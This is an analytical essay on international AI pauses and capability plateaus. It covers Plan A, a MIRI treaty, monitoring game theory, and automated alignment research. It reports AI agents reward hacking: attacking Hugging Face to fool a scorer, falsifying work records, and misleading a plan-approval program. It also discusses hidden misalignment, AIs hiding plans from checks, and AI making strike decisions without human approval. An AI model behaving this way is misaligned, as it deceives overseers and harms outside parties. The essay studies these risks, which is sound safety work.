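In Gan's scenario, a country that pauses alone stays ahead for about a year. If its rival pauses too, neither falls behind, and both can wait much longer. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race. A joint pause at the Automated Coder, with safety research throughout, lowers the risk to 27 per cent if it lasts one year, 7 per cent if it lasts two and 2.3 per cent if it lasts three. These reductions again assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. If each programme stays dangerous until its own takeoff is finished, a two-year joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

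Two groups have worked out in detail how such a pause might hold. The AI Futures Project would let AI reach the level of the best human experts and keep it there for five years. Researchers at MIRI would keep AI close to its level when governments sign an agreement, for decades if necessary.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* came out in July 2026. Its main part, Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the American government handles AI wisely and other countries follow their own interests. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

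In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, so the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing power, then the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. In the early 2030s the two governments set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together. They stop raising it in 2035, at about the level of top-expert-dominating AI, and start again in 2040.

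In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains why it stops there. AI at that level could do an enormous amount of useful work, including on alignment. It would also be similar enough to today's systems that today's imperfect alignment methods might mostly work on it. If they didn't, people could still confine the AI to guarded data centres and monitor it. Alexander thinks careful people could contain AI as good as the best humans, but not a superintelligence. The plateau is therefore close to the highest level at which the plan's authors expect containment to work.

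Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Critics quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* instead expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it behind and America to refuse any deal that gives up its lead, so no deal would be acceptable to both.

The authors are not confident either. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does. A comment on behalf of the team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50 per cent. If those last two figures describe the same future, the authors must expect most breakdowns to end without catastrophe, since about seven in ten would do so even if every catastrophe followed a breakdown.

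### Finding the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to protect each of them even if the other does everything it can to cheat. The proposal starts with chips because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors.

Chips that people have already bought are a little harder to find. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and many of the others are traceable through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of them. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check the monitoring equipment for tampering. This equipment would take one to two years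 to prepare, so a government that wants it ready for a deal in 2029 would have to start by 2027 or 2028. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

The team assumes that both countries hide as many chips as they can, and estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading laboratory had before the deal. The project could hardly use the legal top-expert AI for its research, because monitors would see its requests. The team gives such a project about a 10 per cent chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040.

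### Why publish the research?

An inspector who counts chips can't tell how capable the resulting AI will be, because that also depends on the algorithms. Plan A therefore requires "total research transparency". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. Publication would let outsiders notice dangerous practices and hidden biases, let safety researchers build on each other's work, and let each government see what the other was trying to build. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the plan's "beating heart", because regulators would base their decisions on the published research.

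Companies could still look for better algorithms, but an international body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The team also hoped that companies would do less of this research if they couldn't keep the results to themselves. An interviewer objected that freedom to publish attracts good researchers, as it did at DeepMind and the early OpenAI. A team member found this objection compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

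The plan barely covers how that regulation would work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and destroy it, but gives no procedures for making decisions.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a case to show what could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a training method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics feel that the AI has also become smarter, although the usual tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the method. By the time American and Indian officials have talked, companies in Europe and America seem to have copied it. A month later, a test suggests that the new models may be slightly more inclined to scheme. The American president would have to risk a major diplomatic crisis over a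 small change in one score. The reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

### Data centres in Mongolia

Under Plan A the world keeps making chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* projects that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also use all the banned algorithms at once, because companies would have published them. Together, the extra chips and published algorithms would create a far larger overhang than a year's pause would.

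Plan A would make the build-up reversible. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If either country caught the other cheating, it would cut off the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Each country would keep in storage, out of the rival's reach, about as much computing power as it had before the deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance in AI. Plan A would make that threat easier to carry out by putting the data centres within the rival's reach.

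Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If an explosion takes two weeks or less, the victim has days at most to detect it and act. The cheater could also copy its models and algorithms to another site, send troops to defend its data centres, or disable the shutdown mechanism in advance.

Even a country that could carry out the threat might choose not to. If China caught America cheating and destroyed its data centres, America would destroy China's in return. China's computing power would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth, because America had far more before the deal. China would also have to destroy America's new chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and expect to lose its own. Together these would make up most of both economies. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from striking first in nuclear deterrence would, under Plan A, discourage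 it from punishing a cheat.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could, without human approval, bomb the data centres of a country that broke the treaty. That would prevent human hesitation, but it would give AI control of a military decision years before 2040, when, according to Plan A, people might have AI they could trust with one.

Forethought leans towards starting with a different slowdown, in which countries stop making more chips and let software improve slowly. There would be much less computing power to misuse if the deal failed. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy chips that were already earning money. The main drawback is that large models that reason in readable language may be easier to align than small, efficient ones that don't. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than better hardware. One commenter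 on *AI 2040* estimates that heavy restrictions on chips could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued.

How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the extra chips under Plan A could make it possible.

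### Stopping lower

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much lower plateau. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors watch the training.
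- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

Under the agreement, nobody could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored data centre.

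The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the limits. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover everyone. A deal between only those two would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Members would pressure countries outside the agreement, first with diplomacy and sanctions and eventually by disrupting their AI projects.

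Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can predict at what level AI becomes dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how everyone uses AI as well as what they train, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone. They would also have to control the use of AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find algorithms that make up for missing chips. Every year of delay also adds chips that inspectors would have to find.

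They thought in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. AI already does a growing share of AI research. By their reasoning, a treaty signed in 2029 would probably have to restrict the use of existing models too, and the capability plateau would no longer be very low.

*AI 2040* contains a similar proposal, Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development. In the discussion of the announcement, one author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

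### Too near the edge, or too likely to collapse?

The main objection to Plan A is that its plateau is too close to runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky thinks that a fast-thinking von Neumann who could edit his own code would probably reach superintelligence, and Plan A would have millions of systems at that level working for years. One critic calls a million digital von Neumanns "an apocalyptic event" and expects people to lose control of them whatever the rules. The team replies that regulators would watch all legal research and that illegal projects would have too few chips. Those measures address people who break the rules, but the AI systems themselves might push the frontier forward, and Plan A relies on containment to prevent that.

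The main objection to a low plateau is that it won't last. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI treaty collapses after a long pause in which nothing improved, the race resumes where it stopped. A hidden project might need a little over a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so a longer pause gives it time to succeed. And if chips and algorithms keep improving, a university's computers may one day be able to train dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every computer that powerful. Alexander adds that the world faces other risks during a pause, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help reduce.

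Plan A gives people a reason to keep the deal, because they would get steadily better AI and very fast economic growth. Under MIRI's treaty, they would go without these for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty may not last as long as it needs to, and that a country that left might be able to build superintelligence quickly because it would still have its chips.

The reader who made up the story about the Indian company suggests that countries also destroy much of their chip stock, the advanced chip factories, and the machines that equip those factories. If the agreement then failed, the reader thinks rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement. The objection that a low plateau will collapse is therefore strongest against a treaty that leaves the chip industry intact.

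The team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up AI, though it would matter little in one full of legal AI. The reader answered that hidden chips wear out in about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that its AI would have few robots or computers to take over. The team has a model of secret projects and says it isn't obvious how the two would compare.

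### The time to respond keeps shrinking

Suppose both countries pause at the Automated Coder, with the follower six months behind, and the follower then secretly resumes work. The leader's response window, the time it has to notice and respond, is the time the follower needs to catch up. If the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, this is 12 months. But computing power keeps doubling every six months in Gan's scenario, which doubles the speed of the follower's research every year. The window therefore shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. The follower would catch up in 8.61 months if it restarted after 12 months of pause, and in 5.74 months if it restarted after 24.

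Gan uses a game to work out how long an agreement could survive this. In invented units, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, which is what a country gets if both pause.

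As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32 per cent chance, and faster inspection costs more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | How soon inspectors must find a cheat on average, in months | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
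| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
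|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | They never agree |
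| The countries are equal, and a year's progress is a decisive lead | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the agreement safer, so both countries will give up more to keep it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts through the planned pause. Gan assumes a pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 a country that cheated could not succeed before the planned restart. A slow takeoff gives people much more time to impose a cap, but in this model it hardly changes how long they can keep one.

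These dates depend heavily on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and Gan chose both without evidence. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits all 36 months. But the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if all that matters is who reaches that level first.

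A more worrying assumption is that a country that discovers cheating would really restart. In the game, Gan gives a race a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. With the 80 per cent from his takeoff scenario, that country does better to keep waiting, so its threat to restart deters nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres has the same weakness, because a country is less likely to carry out a more terrible punishment.

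### Could the clock run for five years?

Plan A's pause runs for 60 months, far past any of Gan's dates. By a rough calculation from his equations, the response window in his main example would be about five weeks by the end of such a pause.

But computing power grows more slowly during Plan A's pause than in Gan's example, by between 26 and 100 per cent a year instead of quadrupling. The two countries would also be close to equal, because they publish their algorithms and raise the ceiling together. If a cheat needs a year to gain a decisive lead when the pause begins, Gan's formula for equal countries gives 22 months of cooperation when computing power doubles every year. It gives just over 60 months when computing power grows by 26 per cent a year, so at that rate the agreement could last as long as Plan A requires.

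A cheat would probably need far less than a year, though. By Forethought's figures, two weeks would be enough for an intelligence explosion well before the pause begins. If a cheat needs only two weeks, monitoring has to be about 15 times cheaper than Gan assumes before the countries would agree to pause at all. That may be possible, because Gan's inspectors can take 31 months on average to find a cheat at the start of the pause, while Plan A would have monitoring equipment in every legal data centre all the time. Nobody has worked out what this would cost, or whether it would still catch cheats who had millions of expert AI systems to help them hide.

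Governments could also agree to stop the growth of computing power. The response window would then stay the same for as long as both countries kept to the agreement, unless better algorithms shortened it.

### What happens to a compute limit after five years?

If algorithms improve, new models trained at a fixed legal limit will be more capable every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Other estimates of the yearly reduction range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements that help at any scale amount to only about 9 per cent a year.

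This is what each rate would do to the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in five years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training at the limit would be worth, in today's operations | Operations needed to match today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| 2.5-fold | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

At threefold a year, the limit would allow 243 times as much effective training after five years. By the rule Cunningham and colleagues use, that is worth about 36 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. After a little over four years, developers could also use a training run too small to need approval to match the most capable model the limit allows today.

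Small groups of chips would become more dangerous too. Sixteen H100s, running at about 40 per cent of their top speed, need around five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could, without an inspector present, train an equally capable model in about a week.

Regulators could compensate by lowering the limit every year. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year, and they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, so they want to ban the research that reduces the computing power needed instead. Gradual progress would at least give some warning, but they point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven in one step.

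The faster estimates come from a period when researchers worked freely and their computing power grew every year. Under a treaty that restricted research and capped computing power, progress might be much closer to 9 per cent a year, unless researchers found methods that suit small training runs.

Plan A also calls for slowing algorithmic progress, but publishing the research gives every new idea to anyone with hidden chips. One critic would restrict access to the research to people with security clearance, and would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant in the discussion replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing.

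The speed of algorithmic progress also affects how long Plan A could hold back a secret project. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading laboratory had before the deal could match that laboratory's old models after about three years. It would still need further progress to reach top-expert-dominating AI. The shortage of chips alone would hold the project back for ten years only if efficiency rose by no more than about 40 per cent a year.

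## Would a plateau be safe, and what could be done with the time?

A plateau can be stable, meaning that AI stays at the chosen level, without being safe, meaning that the systems at that level do no great harm in the meantime. Even if an international agreement held for its full term, people could still lose control of the AI they already had. The danger of having a system in use, called its state hazard, lasts as long as the system is in use, and parts of that danger can grow even if no system becomes more capable.

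### What can get worse while capability stands still?

"Human level" describes the ability of one copy of a system. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's picture of the mid-2030s as AI that is like people but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. At that rate, the number of copies would grow between 32-fold and about a thousandfold over Plan A's five-year pause, and rare faults would become common. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous on a given day, a thousand copies would cause an incident about every three years, and a billion copies would cause a thousand incidents a day. Copies of one model share its faults, so a single unusual event could trigger the same fault in many of them at once.

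Criminals and hostile governments can misuse AI at the plateau without any further advance. The AI Futures Project's Plan A might even help them. One reader, in the discussion of the plan, doubts that it is safe to publish all AI research, because people could use new methods to strengthen models that anyone can already download, which can't be recalled.

A few executives, or one president, could also command most of the world's AI workforce. Kokotajlo's remedy is to let others catch up, which would reduce this concentration of power by leaving many similar products competing. But each additional developer at the frontier could be careless or have its models stolen, and misuse becomes harder to prevent as AI spreads.

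In Plan A's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone else lives on a government dividend funded by the proceeds of limits on computing power. Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable materially, but they would depend on the government to keep paying. The institutions that have to maintain the pause would be going through the same upheaval.

Hidden misalignment is the hardest of these dangers to detect. An AI with aims its developers did not intend might behave well until it no longer needs to. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky said he would expect such a system to wait as long as waiting improved its chances. On a plateau, it could wait for years while people gave it more and more responsibility. A few years without incident would therefore be weak evidence that the systems were safe.

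### What happened at Hugging Face

AI far below Plan A's ceiling has already caused harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test.

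The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR does not think that stealing the answers was the main purpose. The agents could already produce correct answers by a shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject those answers, so they also looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

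The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

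No agent in this incident needed to be cleverer than a human expert, but the attack depended on having many agents. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own results so that the rest could learn from them, and the group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. Plan A's plateau would have vastly more copies, each more capable, so it would need much better containment than OpenAI had. The incident also gives some support for stopping for a while, because people found out what had happened, read the agents' reasoning and could start on repairs before the next generation arrived. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

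### The case for the middle

The main reason not to stop well below capable systems, despite the trouble they cause, is that people may need them to make more advanced systems safe.

*AI for AI safety*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can safely use improves their ability to handle the next level of capability, by doing alignment research, measuring risks or helping to enforce limits. In his account, people stay safe as long as the second loop keeps up with the first or holds it back. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, as he says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

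Carlsmith calls the best place to slow down the "sweet spot", where AI is good enough to improve safety radically but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Better precautions widen the sweet spot, and AI could help with them by finding and repairing weak software, watching for escaped AI systems, speeding up vaccines and diagnostics, or designing ways for rival countries to inspect each other's chips. Beyond the sweet spot is a "spicy zone", where AI could take over and people rely on its motives to prevent that.

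He is not sure that the sweet spot exists. By the time AI is good enough to help, it may already be able to take over. Or AI may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to use it, which a plateau would prevent. People might also fail to get good safety work out of the systems, either because they can't tell good work from bad or because the AI sabotages it. A plateau wouldn't solve that problem, but it would give people longer to notice it.

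AI may also become good at capability research well before it becomes good at alignment research. In a race, this could be fatal. Under a cap, the gap matters less if AI becomes good at alignment research somewhere below the cap. If it doesn't, waiting longer won't help, because AI won't get better at alignment research while its capabilities are held fixed.

Plan A puts its ceiling near the top of this range. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that if methods for controlling AI fail below that level, reaching it before pausing probably brings a substantial risk of a takeover. The natural alternative is to stop as soon as people might be unable to control anything smarter. In at least one scenario, the roadmap still favours accepting some of this risk in return for more time to prepare for handing work over to AI.

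### A billion researchers

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's alignment work starts with strong controls, with separately trained AI systems watching each other and teams constantly trying to break the defences. People then use better training data, and methods for examining what happens inside a model, to produce expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, though this isn't certain in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems do alignment research, and the last stage is to use them to develop AI that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.

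Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than a person, would solve it in a few years. Experiments wouldn't speed up as much as thinking, since they need chips and training time, so a few years is more believable than a few weeks.

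He gives several reasons why a few months would still not be enough. Some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Developers may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of those changes may require them to stop and repeat a long training run. Safe systems may also take longer to build, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without.

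The weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument is the assumption that the AI researchers would be honest. A billion researchers who hid their mistakes, or worked towards something else, would be worse than none. His argument therefore requires people to align human-level AI fairly well before it can help them align anything stronger. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve the problem if they carried out Plan A really well, but overall he expects that they won't solve it in time.

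Others would also stop around this level, for similar reasons. One commenter on *The Checklist* proposes a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI, which they find far scarier than AI at the level of top experts. They would use the time to build systems trustworthy enough to take over the work from people.

Some readers of Plan A would rather make people more intelligent. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that a long halt should be used for this, because alignment may be as far beyond us as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. Kokotajlo replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The disagreement affects how high a plateau should be, because if alignment is too hard for human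 researchers and AI researchers can't be trusted, a low plateau lasting decades makes more sense than a high one lasting five years.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

There is now some direct evidence that AI can do alignment research, at least of a well-defined kind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment carried out largely at Anthropic. It covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user, power seeking and making things up, in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a model.

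Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before it saw any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents then shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, and a method had to improve the model's result on every test to get a combined score above zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

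The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The repairs were only partial, and for flattery, two full runs closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that Chen and colleagues gave a human idea to start from did no better than those that chose their own direction.

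Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest between AI and people. The human researchers could not test an idea and then improve it, which is most of research. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its advantage is luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment does show that AI can search through far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to each researcher.

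In a smaller trial, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to an alignment score of 65 per cent on a simulated audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. People would need weaker models to train stronger ones when they leave a plateau, but the step in this trial was tiny. The two models are 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which equals about a third more training compute by the rule Cunningham and colleagues use. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

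The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues caught them partly by reading their reasoning, and warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

This connects awkwardly with Hugging Face. In one comparison, agents that could not read each other's results closed 17 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for agents that could. That comes from a single pair of runs, so the true difference may be smaller. But if sharing results makes AI researchers more useful, people who depend on their work during a plateau can't simply isolate every copy, and will have to monitor a great deal of communication between copies.

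The larger limitation is the type of problem. Public tests already existed for these faults, so a program could check whether a method had worked. Nobody has such a test for a model's hidden aims, or for faults that appear only in more capable systems. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to slow down as it moves on to faults that appear only after days of work, while capability research keeps getting quick feedback. A plateau would help a good deal, because slow alignment research is much less dangerous when capabilities are not advancing faster.

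### Do the lessons carry over?

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a successful plateau would not be a good reason to go on to the next level. His objection would apply even if, after five years, every known fault were rare, the tests were thorough, and AI systems had helped to write a convincing explanation of why the next level would be safe.

He describes people who train an AI not to plot against them on easy tasks, where they can see any plotting. They then check it on harder tasks where plotting would still show. The first few methods fail this check, so they keep trying until one passes. When they use that method on a system clever enough to hide its plans, it fails for the first time, and they can't recover. The check was a real test, but because they used it to choose among many methods, the one they chose may only be good at passing such checks.

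Suppose, for example, people try 1,000 safety methods, of which 20 work at every level of capability. Each of the other 980 has a one-in-ten chance of passing a round of checks. About 98 bad methods pass the first round along with the 20 good ones, so a method that passes has only a 17 per cent chance of being good.

The usual reply is that people don't have to make one great leap. They can raise the ceiling slightly, repeat all the checks on the new systems, and go back if anything looks wrong. Kokotajlo expects several such halts. Whether they help depends on whether each round can catch what the last one missed:

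| Rounds passed | Chance that the method is good, if each round is a fresh test | Chance if the same flaws escape every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

Small steps are an excellent plan in the case the middle column describes. In the last column, the flaw appears only once an AI can escape or fool the people checking it, so no number of earlier rounds would reveal it.

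Yudkowsky expects the second situation. He thinks that once an AI can make long-term plans against people, learning to hide them is nearly trivial, so even a very small advance could make the checks useless. If plotting disappeared after a round of safety training, he would expect the developers to see this as a success. But he also gave better than even odds that an AI would first realise it could gain by taking over, and only later realise that it should hide this. There might then be a period when bad intentions are visible, and a plateau during that period would be extremely valuable.

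The 2026 incidents fit somewhere between the two views. OpenAI's agents already worked out how someone might read the record of their actions, and falsified small parts of it. They reasoned about this openly, in text that investigators could read. By Yudkowsky's scheme, they had begun to hide their actions but not their thoughts. If developers now train agents not to write such reasoning down, the behaviour could continue without that warning.

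People could gather better evidence during a plateau:

- They could fix a safety method and its tests in advance, then apply both unchanged to a series of stronger models. If failures become steadily rarer or stay at a constant low rate, small steps look safer. A sudden rise when models learn to recognise tests would favour Yudkowsky.
- One team could deliberately train a model to hide an aim, and another could try to find it using only methods developed on weaker models. A flaw that people plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so failure would tell us more than success.
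- Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of models, using what was known about the previous one. Developers have several generations of old models to try this on. If the predictions keep missing the important faults, nobody should trust a similar prediction about the first model above the ceiling.
- Developers could repeat the Anthropic experiment with extensive further training after the repair, since Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs survive it.

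All of this evidence would come from systems that cannot take over, so applying it to the first system that can will require some extrapolation. An explanation of why a method works would help more than many more passed tests, as Fermi's theory did when he was working out how high to build his nuclear pile. Without such an explanation, the sensible choice is to stay at the plateau, which Plan A allows for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

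In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith concludes that the attempt could fail in many ways but that people should still try extremely hard to make it work. He adds that they have to make time for it, so holding back capability remains very important. That position seems reasonable even if one accepts most of Yudkowsky's objection, because it is still much better for people to learn at a plateau that their methods don't carry over than to learn it from the next system.

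### Who pays for the wait?

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* lists "far too slow" among the common criticisms of the plan. The moral version of this criticism is serious. About 60 million people die every year, so about 300 million would die during a five-year pause, and a safe superintelligence might be able to save most of them.

One answer is to compare these deaths with the deaths the pause prevents. Those 300 million people are about 4 per cent of everyone alive. If the pause lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 4 percentage points, it saves more of the people now living than are lost to the delay, even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would have ended all deaths immediately. By the same arithmetic, a 30-year halt means nearly 2 billion deaths and has to lower the risk by more than 20 points. Bostrom's paper on timing does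 this sort of calculation much more carefully.

A high plateau also delivers many of the benefits. In Plan A, AI as good as the best medical researchers works throughout the pause, and countries limit their economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. The people who lose are those only superintelligence could have saved in time. Someone dying now might rationally prefer an earlier launch with a 10 per cent risk of disaster to a safe one in 2040, and that person's loss is just as large even though others gain more from waiting.

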